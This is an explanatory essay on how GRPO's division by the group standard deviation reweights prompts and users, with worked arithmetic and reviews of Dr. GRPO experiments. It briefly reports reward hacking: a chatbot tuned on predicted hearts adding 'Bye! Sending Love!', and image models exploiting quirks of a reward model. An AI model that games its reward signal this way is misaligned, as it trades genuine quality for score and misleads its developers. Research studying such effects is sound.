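# Dividing GRPO advantages by each group's standard deviation: how it reweights prompts and users

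## How GRPO turns outcomes into updates, and where users enter

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training language models. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. GRPO was first used in mathematics, where the right answer is the same whoever asks. Developers now also train models on users' reactions, and some users rate nearly everything highly while others rate nearly everything low. How GRPO handles those differences depends on which responses share a group and on two steps of arithmetic, subtracting the group's average score and dividing by its standard deviation.

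### From a reward to an update

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y in context x. The context is everything the model conditions on, which is the prompt and, where users matter, the user who sent it. Because the draws are random, the model can give many different responses in the same context, and each one it writes is a *sampled response*. The *reward* R is a number for that response. It can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a user's star rating, or the output of a *reward model*, a separate model trained to predict how people would judge the response.

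Training aims to raise the average reward. The trouble is that the model's parameters affect the reward only indirectly, by changing which responses come up. The *policy gradient* gets around this with an identity:

∇ E[R] = E[ R · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Moving the parameters along ∇ log π(y | x) makes response y more likely. To apply the identity, we sample a response, score it, and move the parameters in this direction in proportion to the score.

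Following the recipe literally makes learning slow, because the useful signal is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 9, 8, 9 and 8. The update pushes all four probabilities up, and pushes the 9s only slightly harder. Over enough samples, the model still learns to prefer the 9s, because probabilities must sum to one and the responses that get weaker pushes become less likely.

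The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the usual reward in that context. This reduces the noise without changing the average update. The average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own responses is zero, again because probabilities sum to one, so a baseline that is the same for every response to x contributes nothing on average. The reward minus the baseline is the simplest form of an *advantage*. Training reinforces responses with positive advantages and discourages those with negative advantages, more strongly the larger the advantage's magnitude.

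### The GRPO formula

Before GRPO, the standard method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which takes its baseline from a *value model*, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in open language models, introduced GRPO to eliminate that network. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train well, because it has to be accurate at every token, while a reward model usually gives a score only at the end of a response.

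GRPO replaces it with more sampling. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The method then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

Every token of response i receives the same advantage A_i. The original experiments used G = 64 and about 144,000 training questions. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The full training objective also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model, but neither part depends on how rewards compare within a group.

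*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) still used the formula unchanged to train a small model on GSM8K. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

Centring subtracts the group's mean reward, which serves as the baseline described above. Because the mean includes the response's own reward, centring also multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, a reduction of under 2% for a group of 64. If all groups are the same size, this factor is the same for every context and acts like a slightly lower learning rate. The division can't be justified as a baseline in the same way. It multiplies everything a context contributes by 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of that group's rewards, and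 this factor (the context weight) can differ between contexts.

### Generous users and strict users

Rewards in mathematics usually come from checking an answer, but in a deployed product they may come from what users do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot on "Love Reactions", a heart that a user can attach to a response. They list other signals that could serve as rewards: a thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes collecting billions of tokens of user interactions with the current model, turning them into reward signals, and producing a new version every five hours.

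Outcomes of this kind depend on the response and also on the person. The simplest way to write that down is an additive model:

R = a_u + q(x, y) + noise

Here a_u is the generosity of user u, or how high or low that person's ratings run regardless of the response, and q(x, y) is the quality of response y in context x. The noise covers everything else, including the user's own inconsistency. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) notes that the same person may rate the same item differently when asked again, and that answers are more stable at the extremes of the scale than in the middle. Recommender systems have long used similar models. The course notes *Recommender Systems* correct ratings with a global offset and offsets for each user and item, because some users generally rate substantially higher or lower than others.

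How much harm a_u does depends on how users are matched with responses. If they are matched at random for a given prompt, a user's generosity only adds noise. Lenient and strict users are equally likely to see a good response, so a_u averages out, though perhaps slowly.

The problem is worse when certain kinds of users systematically receive certain kinds of responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that this is likely whenever the people who score the responses also wrote the prompts. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get replies full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. Someone who looks only at the scores would conclude that users in general like jargon.

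Differences in how generously users rate can mislead a reward model in the same way. Suppose that half of all users are lenient and give every reply an 8, and half are strict and give every reply a 2. Lenient users write chatty prompts and get chatty replies 80% of the time, while strict users get them 20% of the time. Chatty replies then average 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and plain replies average 3.2. A reward model trained on these ratings that saw only the style of each reply would score chatty replies 3.6 points higher, even though style has no effect on any user's ratings. This is user-level confounding, in which a response gets credit for an outcome that was due to the kind of user who received it.

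Centring removes generosity when every reward in the group comes from the same user. Suppose a lenient user would rate four responses 9, 8, 9, 8, and a strict user would rate the same four 3, 2, 3, 2. The lenient user's lowest rating is five points above the strict user's highest. Subtracting the group means, 8.5 and 2.5, leaves +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 for both users. The generosity term a_u cancels because it appears once in each reward and once in the mean, so only differences in quality and noise remain.

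Centring discards the overall level of the rewards but keeps the differences between responses, so it loses little that is useful for deciding which response is better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make a related observation about reward models fitted to pairwise choices. Adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the data can determine only the differences between responses to the same prompt, not absolute levels.

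The mean reward that centring discards can also reflect how well the model serves a user, not just how generously that user rates. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes some users whose preferences are easy to satisfy, such as people who want concise replies, and others whose preferences are hard to satisfy, such as people who want highly technical, domain-specific ones. The second kind would have low average rewards even without being strict, because the model serves them badly. Their low mean looks the same as a strict rater's, and centring removes both.

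### Three ways to form a group

The cancellation works only if all the rewards in a group contain the same a_u. This depends on how the developer assembles the group, which differs among papers on GRPO and users.

In the arrangement closest to the original method, each group contains several responses to one prompt for one user. Wang and colleagues set up standard GRPO this way, drawing each group for a single user preference and a single prompt. But a deployed user normally sees only one response and may not react even to that one, so a reward model or a simulated user has to supply the reactions to the others.

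Han and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the chance that a chatbot's response would receive a heart. They built a million examples from production traffic, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response and a label for whether a heart followed. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so they oversampled those messages to make up 10% of the set. During training, the language model wrote four responses to a prompt, and the update used the one the classifier scored highest. This best-of-four sampling differs from GRPO but also compares responses within one context, so a user's general fondness for hearts would raise all four scores together and leave the ranking unchanged.

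Centring does not correct for a confounded reward model. If the model adds 3.6 points for chattiness, as in the example above, the error affects every group that mixes chatty and plain replies, and subtracting the mean does not remove it. Something similar may have happened at Meta, where Han and colleagues observed that users often left a heart when closing a conversation warmly, and that models trained too hard on the predicted hearts began adding lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". One reading is that the classifier credited the farewell for hearts that users left because the conversation was ending warmly. That would be the same mechanism, with the situation as the confounder instead of the user.

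Some research datasets include one person's ratings of several answers to the same prompt. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants scored 68,371 responses, each linked to a pseudonymous ID. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on that dataset, participants wrote their own opening prompt and rated replies from up to four different models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying score of 1 to 100. In a GRPO group, by contrast, all the responses come from the model being trained.

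A developer who wants to use real reactions directly might instead form a group from several users who sent the same prompt, with one response and one rating per user. a_u then differs within the group, so subtracting the group mean doesn't remove it. Suppose two lenient and two strict users each rate one response, one response in each pair is a point better than the other, and the four ratings average 5.5.

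| User and response | Rating | Minus the user's own mean | Minus the pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, better response | 9 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Lenient, worse response | 8 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Strict, better response | 3 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Strict, worse response | 2 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

With the pooled mean, training reinforces the worse response that a lenient user saw and discourages the better response that a strict user saw. If users were paired with responses at random, these errors largely cancel over many groups, but each group still has a three-point error and only a half-point signal. The errors may not cancel if users choose which responses to rate, because the training data may then pair certain users with certain responses more often than chance would.

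Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, bound the error of pooling by comparing the pooled advantage with one computed from the user's own mean and spread. The error comes from the gap between the user's average reward and the pooled average, and from the gap between the user's spread and the pooled spread. In the table, the first gap is 3 points for every user. The second is also large, since each user's ratings have a spread of 0.5 and the pooled ratings have a spread of about 3. Both gaps vanish (apart from sampling error) when the group contains a single user's rewards for a single prompt, so this is better described as a bias of pooling than as a structural bias of standard GRPO, which is how Zhang and colleagues present it.

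The remaining option is to compare each reward with the same user's past rewards. If a lenient user's ratings have averaged 8.5 so far, a new 9 counts as +0.5, and so does a 3 from a strict user who averages 2.5. This method needs only one response per user, so it suits deployment. Zhang and colleagues keep a running mean and variance of each user's rewards, and Wang and colleagues keep them for clusters of users. The weakness is that a user's history mixes different prompts. When a user who normally gives 8.5 asks something the model handles poorly, every response may earn a 6 or 7 and so count as a failure, even the best one.

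From here on, a group means several responses to one user and one prompt, scored by a reward model or a simulated user, unless stated otherwise. Under the additive model, centring such a group does little except remove a_u. Real users can also differ in how far apart they rate good and bad responses. A third user might rate the same four responses 10, 2, 10, 2. Centring then gives +4, −4, +4, −4, which are eight times the size of the values for the lenient and strict users. Centring has removed the differences in level between users but not this difference in scale.

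## What dividing by the group's spread does to each context's weight

Dividing by the spread removes differences in scale. The ratings 9, 8, 9, 8 and 10, 2, 10, 2 have spreads of 0.5 and 4, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread turns both into +1, −1, +1, −1. Contexts can also differ in spread when all rewards use the same scale, because a model succeeds almost every time in some contexts and about half the time in others. The division removes those differences in spread too. Its effect is easiest to work out when rewards are 0 or 1, since the spread then depends only on the fraction of responses in the group that succeeded.

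### Two groups of eight

Suppose a model writes eight responses in each of two contexts. In the first, seven succeed and one fails. In the second, four succeed and four fail. With k successes among G responses, the mean reward is k/G and the spread is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

| | 7 successes, 1 failure | 4 successes, 4 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Spread σ | 0.331 | 0.5 |
| Centred reward of a success | +0.125 | +0.5 |
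| Centred reward of a failure | −0.875 | −0.5 |
| Advantage of a success after division | +0.38 | +1 |
| Advantage of a failure after division | −2.65 | −1 |
| Context weight 1/σ | 3.02 | 2 |
| Mean absolute value before division | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute value after division | 0.66 | 1 |

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) derives the divided advantages as √((G − k)/k) for a success and −√(k/(G − k)) for a failure.

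Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap between the two groups, but the evenly split group still has the larger average absolute advantage. The lone failure in the first group has an advantage of −2.65, by far the largest in magnitude in either group, but the seven successes beside it get only 0.38 each. The group's average absolute advantage is therefore 0.66, against 1 in the evenly split group. Before the division, the 7–1 group's average was 44% of the even group's, and afterwards it is 66%.

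Over a training run, more and more groups resemble the first one. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes this in models that learn to answer most questions correctly. Most responses are then successes in groups with few failures, so their advantages are close to zero, while a shrinking number of failures get increasingly large negative advantages.

### The update is the spread times a contrast

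The advantages are only half of the update. Each one multiplies a direction in parameter space, s_i = ∇ log π(y_i | x), which makes response i more likely. (Statisticians call s_i the *score* of the response, which has nothing to do with its reward.) The update for one context is the average of A_i · s_i over the group. Let s̄₊ be the mean of s_i over the successes and s̄₋ the mean over the failures. Putting in the closed-form advantages gives

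g = (1/G) · [ k · √((G − k)/k) · s̄₊ − (G − k) · √(k/(G − k)) · s̄₋ ]

Both coefficients inside the brackets simplify to √(k(G − k)), and dividing that by G gives σ. So with the division,

g = σ · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

The centre-only update is σ times this, because its advantages are σ times as large:

g = σ² · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the first result the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact for any group size and any number of parameters if rewards are 0 or 1. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) had already stated both forms in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, and they credit the divided one to earlier work by Deng and others. Both papers leave out the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They also assume a single update from each batch of responses, so GRPO's limit on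 the size of a policy change has no effect.

Of the two groups of eight, the even one has the larger coefficient both with the division (0.5 versus 0.331) and without it (0.25 versus 0.109).

Bay and Yearick go further and describe σ as the length of the update. That is true when the contrast s̄₊ − s̄₋ has length one, as it does in their simulation, but in a language model the contrast's length varies too. In a 7–1 group, s̄₋ comes from a single response, so its noise isn't averaged out and the contrast is noisier than in an even group. In the extreme case where the eight directions s_i are at right angles to one another and equally long, the length of the update depends only on the sum of the squared advantages. The division sets that sum to G in every group that has both successes and failures, so all such groups would move the parameters equally far. The part of the movement that points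 consistently from failures towards successes would still shrink with σ, and that is the part that adds up over many updates.

### The objective behind the division

Averaging over many groups shows what the division makes the model maximize. In a very large group, the share of successes settles at the success rate p, and the spread settles at √(p(1 − p)). The contrast also has a simple limit. By the policy gradient identity, the mean of s over successes, times p, equals ∇p. The mean of s over all responses is zero, so the mean over failures, times (1 − p), must equal −∇p. Therefore

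s̄₊ − s̄₋ → ∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p / (p(1 − p))

The centre-only update multiplies ∇p / (p(1 − p)) by σ² = p(1 − p), which leaves ∇p, so it performs gradient ascent on the success rate. GRPO multiplies by σ, which leaves ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). Since the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin √p over contexts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived this objective, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derived it independently in the same month.

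The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the context weight 1/σ in the large-group limit. It is 2 for a context where the model succeeds half the time and 4.6 where it succeeds 5% or 95% of the time. Raising a success rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.020 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 5% to 6% adds 0.044. Both improvements count for 0.01 in the plain average success rate.

Bay and Yearick cite a statistical use of this function from 1936. If you estimate a success rate p from G trials, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/G, which depends on p. Applying 2 arcsin √p to the estimate makes the variance roughly 1/G for any p. GRPO's designers did not present the division this way, and the connection alone doesn't make the function a good objective.

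Both objectives increase with p, so a model flexible enough to succeed every time in every context would maximize both. With a single context, there is nothing to reweight. Their optima differ when the same parameters serve many contexts and raising the success rate in one lowers it in another. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any transform of the success rate over the success rate itself, and they find it hard to predict how the choice matters in practice.

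### More weight than before, still a smaller coefficient

Two groups of researchers use the term "difficulty bias" for what seem to be opposite problems with GRPO's weighting. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the centre-only Dr. GRPO, argue that the division gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, argue that GRPO gives these questions too little weight.

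The disagreement comes from the starting point. The table compares contexts in the large-group limit.

| Success rate p | Coefficient on the contrast, centre-only: p(1 − p) | Coefficient with division: √(p(1 − p)) | Context weight: 1/√(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.218 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 10.1 |

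Liu and colleagues compare GRPO with the centre-only update, as in the last column. Dividing by the spread multiplies the coefficient of a context with a 5% success rate by 4.6, and that of an evenly split context by 2. Li and colleagues compare contexts with each other under GRPO, as in the third column, where the 5% context has less than half the coefficient of the evenly split one. The division therefore increases the coefficients of low-spread contexts by the largest factor, but the evenly split context still has the largest coefficient.

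The choice of measure leads to opposite remedies. Liu and colleagues stop dividing by σ, while Li and colleagues remove the coefficient so that the contrast counts equally at every success rate, which in this notation means dividing by σ a second time. Davis and Recht point out that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives an objective close to the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, it soon got more questions right every time, and fewer wrong every time, than the same model trained with GRPO.

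Dr. GRPO's coefficient, p(1 − p), worsens the imbalance that *DisCO* criticizes, by that paper's own measure, although Li and colleagues say it mitigates it. A context with a 5% success rate has 19% of the coefficient of a context with a 50% success rate without the division, and 44% with it.

### How far apart two weights can be

In the large-group limit, the context weight grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Real groups are finite, and with 0/1 rewards this caps the weight. A group with any spread at all has at least one success and one failure, so its σ is at least √(G − 1)/G. The largest possible σ is 1/2. The weights of two groups can therefore differ by at most

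G / (2√(G − 1))

When every group contains both 0 and 1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation increases one group's weight relative to another's by at most a factor of 1.51 for groups of 8, 2.07 for groups of 16 and 4.03 for groups of 64. With eight responses, the difference is largest between a 7–1 split, where the division multiplies advantages by 3.02, and a 4–4 split, where it multiplies them by 2. The ratio of the two is 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to recommend items, gives the same bound for groups of eight and calls the division harmless for 0/1 rewards.

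The average effect on a context is smaller still. For a context with p = 0.05 and groups of eight, the true spread is 0.218, but every mixed group has a measured spread of at least 0.331, because it contains at least one success and one failure. Dividing by this larger spread gives a smaller boost. Averaged over all possible groups, the division raises the context's weight relative to one with p = 0.5 by a factor of 1.33, compared with 2.29 in the large-group limit.

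Bay and Yearick express this shortfall as the fraction of the large-group update that a group of a given size achieves on average. A group of eight achieves 93% at p = 0.5 but only 54% at p = 0.05. Reaching 95% takes 11 responses at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.05. With the division in place, a developer who raises the group size from 8 to 64 to reduce noise therefore also shifts weight towards the easiest and hardest contexts. Changing G rescales the centre-only update by the same factor in every context, so the relative weights stay the same.

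None of these caps apply when rewards can take any value. Suppose a reward model scores one response 0.81 and the other seven 0.80. The spread is 0.0033 and the context weight is 302. The advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, the same as if the first response had succeeded and the rest had failed. As *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) observes, when a group contains just two reward values, the divided advantages depend only on how many responses got each value, not on the size of the gap between the values.

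*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in absolute value, where G is the group size. For a group of eight, that limit is 2.65. A group with a tiny spread therefore produces an update of ordinary size, but one based on a reward difference that may mean nothing. There is no limit on how much the division can magnify that difference.

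*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows how this can arise from averaging people's answers. If the reward is the fraction of n people who named a recommended item, the division can magnify one person's vote up to n times. A list that includes an item named by one person in 40 can get the same advantage as a list that includes an item all 40 named. In one run with this averaged reward and per-group division, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model diverged. Its KL divergence, a measure of how far a model has drifted, rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model, with an added control on length, trained normally, so the paper treats the n-fold magnification as a worst case.

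In image generation, according to *Pref-GRPO* (2025), reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images made from one prompt. Dividing by the small spread turns those differences into large advantages, an effect the paper calls "illusory advantage", and the image model learns to exploit quirks of the reward model. *RAGEN-2* (2026) makes a related point formally for language-model agents. Other things equal, the minimum squared error of the divided gradient estimate grows in proportion to 1/σ², so the contexts with the least variation in reward get the noisiest updates.

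Implementations usually divide by σ + ε, where ε is a small positive constant, so the weight can't exceed 1/ε. This limit is very high when ε is tiny, and a large ε changes the method. Davis and Recht show that, with 0/1 rewards, increasing ε moves GRPO's objective back towards the plain success rate. With ε = 1, the 7–1 and 4–4 groups would have weights of 0.75 and 0.67, a ratio of 1.13 instead of 1.51 without ε.

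Training on user reactions often uses continuous rewards, such as a predicted star rating or a predicted chance of a heart. These can vary by any amount within a group, so the figure of 1.51 does not apply to them.

### Silent groups

If all eight responses succeed, or all eight fail, every centred reward is zero. The spread is zero as well, and ε prevents a division by zero. The group contributes nothing with or without the division. With 0/1 rewards, the probability of such a silent group is

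p^G + (1 − p)^G

In a group of eight, the chance that all responses get the same reward, making every advantage zero, is under 1% when the success rate p is 0.5, but 66% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. Larger groups make this less likely unless p is exactly 0 or 1, in which case it always happens.

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero, but the model can still change because GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model remains active. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Its answers still quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter answers incur a smaller penalty.

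Groups that give no training signal can also become more common as training goes on. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone interfaces, groups with equal or almost equal rewards persisted throughout training and tended to increase. The paper attributes this to coarse rewards and to the model becoming more deterministic, so that it was consistently right on some prompts and consistently wrong on others. Some systems, such as DAPO, discard groups that give no signal and sample more to replace them.

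Looking only at the groups that remain introduces a bias, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. In a context with p = 0.05, about a third of groups of eight are mixed. Their average success rate is about 15%, three times the true rate, because each contains at least one success. Centring therefore subtracts a baseline that is too high on average. When p is above 1/2, the baseline is too low on average. When p is below 1/G, the baseline is too high in every mixed group, because a mixed group's success rate is at least 1/G.

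The bias remains after dividing by σ. In the same 5% context, a success would have an advantage of 4.36 if calculated from the true mean and spread. In a group of eight, its advantage averages 2.35 and can't exceed 2.65. Yang and colleagues prove that the divided advantage of a success in a mixed group is too low on average whenever p is below 1/G, and too high on average whenever p is above (G − 1)/G. They also show that a similar bias can arise with continuous rewards if training skips groups whose rewards are too close together. They correct for the bias by adjusting advantages with a running estimate of each prompt's difficulty for the current model, and report consistent gains on five mathematics benchmarks.

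Centre-only training does not neglect hard contexts. Over all groups, including silent ones, the baseline is right on average, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Silent groups contribute zero, but mixed groups compensate because their σ² is too high. At p = 0.05, σ² is at least 0.109 in any mixed group, while its true value is 0.048. The two effects cancel, so the average centre-only update is (G − 1)/G times ∇p at every success rate.

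The selection changes the relative weights if a trainer keeps sampling the same context until it gets a mixed group. A 5% context would then contribute about three times as much as before, while an even context's contribution would barely change. Filling the gap with other prompts from the same pool avoids this, because every prompt's expected contribution rises by the same factor.

### How much gradient moves on real problems

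How much this reweighting matters depends on how many contexts have success rates near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick estimated this for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each with a solve rate from 64 attempts by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The rates cluster at both ends, with 4.0% of the problems never solved and 7.2% solved on every attempt.

They then computed the share of the total gradient that would come from extreme problems, those with solve rates below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, this share is 13.9% for the centre-only update and 24.7% with the division. The share from problems with solve rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. These figures come from summing p(1 − p) for the centre-only update and √(p(1 − p)) with the division, which assumes the contrast is equally long for every problem. The calculation used a fixed set of problems and did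 not involve training a language model.

The 24.7% figure is also too high for common group sizes. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, the division raised the extreme prompts' share only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Most of the large-group effect disappears because the spread measured in small groups is too high for extreme prompts, as in the 5% example above.

On Big-Math at G = 8, silent groups, which contribute nothing, have a much larger effect than the shift in weight among the problems that do contribute. By the formula, 44% of problems would produce a silent group at G = 8, 59% at G = 4 and 17% at G = 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the estimate doesn't depend much on the formula. On 11.2% of problems, all 64 recorded attempts had the same outcome, so any group drawn from them would be silent.

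The simulation used 6,000 prompts, each with a single parameter that set its success rate, and no language model. The starting rates came from the Big-Math distribution. Bay and Yearick trained the parameters for 150 steps under three rules: GRPO, the centre-only update, and a version that resampled silent groups, as DAPO does. The initially hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Resampling was the fastest of the three but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

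The gap between 0.99 and 0.88 is weaker evidence that the division helps hard prompts than it looks, because the division both enlarges all updates and gives hard prompts more relative weight. With groups of eight, it multiplies the average update by about 2.8 at p = 0.05 and by about 2.1 at p = 0.5. If both rules used the same learning rate, most of the extra speed on hard prompts came from taking larger steps overall, and a higher learning rate might have given the centre-only update much of the same benefit. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so learning one could neither help nor hurt another. In a language model, all contexts share the same parameters, which is why their relative weights matter.

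## The case for removing the division

The best-known objection to the division is that it changes what training maximizes. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, start from the usual reinforcement learning objective, the average reward over the training questions, which weights each question by how often it comes up. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves, because their standard deviations are small. Liu and colleagues call this "question-level difficulty bias". Another objection is that when outcomes depend partly on chance, so does the standard deviation, and dividing by it can do more than reweight questions.

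### Why subtracting is harmless and dividing is not

Let J(x) be the expected reward in context x, and let s again stand for ∇ log π(y | x). With a baseline b(x), the average update in that context is

E[(R − b(x)) · s] = E[R · s] − b(x) · E[s] = ∇J(x)

The baseline can take any value in each context and still drop out, because E[s] = 0. The group mean isn't quite such a baseline, since it includes the response's own reward. But Liu and colleagues show that multiplying the centred rewards by G/(G − 1) gives exactly the unbiased advantages you would get by using the mean reward of the other responses as the baseline.

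A divisor c(x) does not drop out:

E[(R − b(x)) · s / c(x)] = ∇J(x) / c(x)

If c were the same in every context, it would only change the learning rate. When c varies, the sum over contexts is no longer the gradient of the average reward, and it can even point the wrong way. Suppose a small change to a shared parameter raises the success rate from 50% to 53% in one context and lowers it from 95% to 93% in another. If the two contexts are equally common, the change raises the average reward. In the large-group limit, though, the division multiplies the 3-point gain by 2 and the 2-point loss by 4.6, so GRPO pushes the parameter in the opposite direction. With groups of eight, the second context gets only about 1.33 times the weight of the first, so the gain still outweighs the loss.

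This derivation shows that GRPO does not maximize average reward over the training questions. A developer may not want to maximize exactly that, since the mix of training questions is itself a choice, often a fairly arbitrary one, and someone who cares about rarely solved questions could reasonably want to give them more weight. I think the fair complaint is that the division sets these weights implicitly, using a statistic that nobody chose for that purpose.

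### The Dr. GRPO experiment

Besides the division, Dr. GRPO removes *length normalization*, which divides each response's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens. This normalization gives a correct answer of 100 tokens ten times as much reinforcement per token as a correct answer of 1,000 tokens. Wrong answers are penalized in the same proportion, so training discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones.

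Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. They used the R1 template, a prompt format that asks the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The training questions came from MATH, and the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

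Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter. Liu and colleagues claim only that the method maintains reasoning performance while improving token efficiency. They saw a similar difference in length when they repeated the comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining.

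None of this isolates the division. The clearest result is about length, and length normalization explains it without any help from σ.

The paper's headline result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division either. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 and averaged 51.4% over the five benchmarks, but the models it beat also differed in many other parts of their training. In *GPG*, Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the result with the released code and got 30.0% and 47.8%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop there amounts to four problems.

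### Removing only the division

Chu and colleagues also compared the methods directly and observed that Dr. GRPO "did not significantly outperform GRPO". They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH questions, rewarding only accuracy. GRPO and Dr. GRPO both averaged 43.7% on five benchmarks.

Their own method, Group Policy Gradient, simplifies GRPO by removing the reference model and the limit on policy changes. They ran it with and without the division, a comparison missing from the Dr. GRPO experiment. The average was 45.3% with the division and 43.9% without it.

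I wouldn't read much into that gap in the average. It comes entirely from AMC23, a benchmark with 40 problems, where the score was 60.0% with the division and 52.5% without it, a difference of three problems. On the much larger MATH-500, the version without the division did better, at 76.3% against 73.6%.

Chu and colleagues suggest that the division helped by correcting the size of the update. Silent groups contribute zero but still count in the batch average, so updates shrink as silent groups become more common. The average standard deviation in their run was between 0.10 and 0.35, so dividing by it enlarged the updates again. When they dropped the division and averaged only over groups that produced a signal, the score rose to 47.8%. If their explanation is right, a developer can get the benefit without reweighting questions. By contrast, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats the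 division as a useful adaptive step size.

Other comparisons on mathematics also find little benefit from removing the division. *GEPO* (2025) reports slightly better performance without normalization. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about a billion parameters on GSM8K for 80 steps. The standard run reached 52.6%, and two runs of Dr. GRPO with different random seeds reached 52.9% and 54.4%. These gains of 0.3 and 1.8 points could be due to chance, since the two seeds differ by 1.5 points. The Dr. GRPO runs again removed length normalization as well as the division.

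Outside mathematics, removing the division sometimes hurts performance. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Over five runs, average accuracy was similar with the division (30.2%) and without it (29.3%), but removing the division reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76% to zero. In *GAGPO* (2026), which trains agents on tasks with many steps, removing normalization hurt performance more than removing any other component tested, although "normalization" there may include more than the division.

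For tasks where a program checks the answer, the case for removing the division rests more on the derivation than on benchmark scores. The experimental evidence for removing it is stronger when rewards are noisy.

### Noise in groups with little spread

Reward models give continuous scores that contain errors. Suppose a reward model gives four equally good responses scores of 0.81, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.79. The standard deviation is 0.01, and it comes entirely from noise. In another group, two responses are much better than the other two, and the scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

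| | Centred rewards | Advantages after division |
|---|---|---|
| Four equally good responses | ±0.01 | ±1 |
| Two good and two poor responses | ±0.20 | ±1 |

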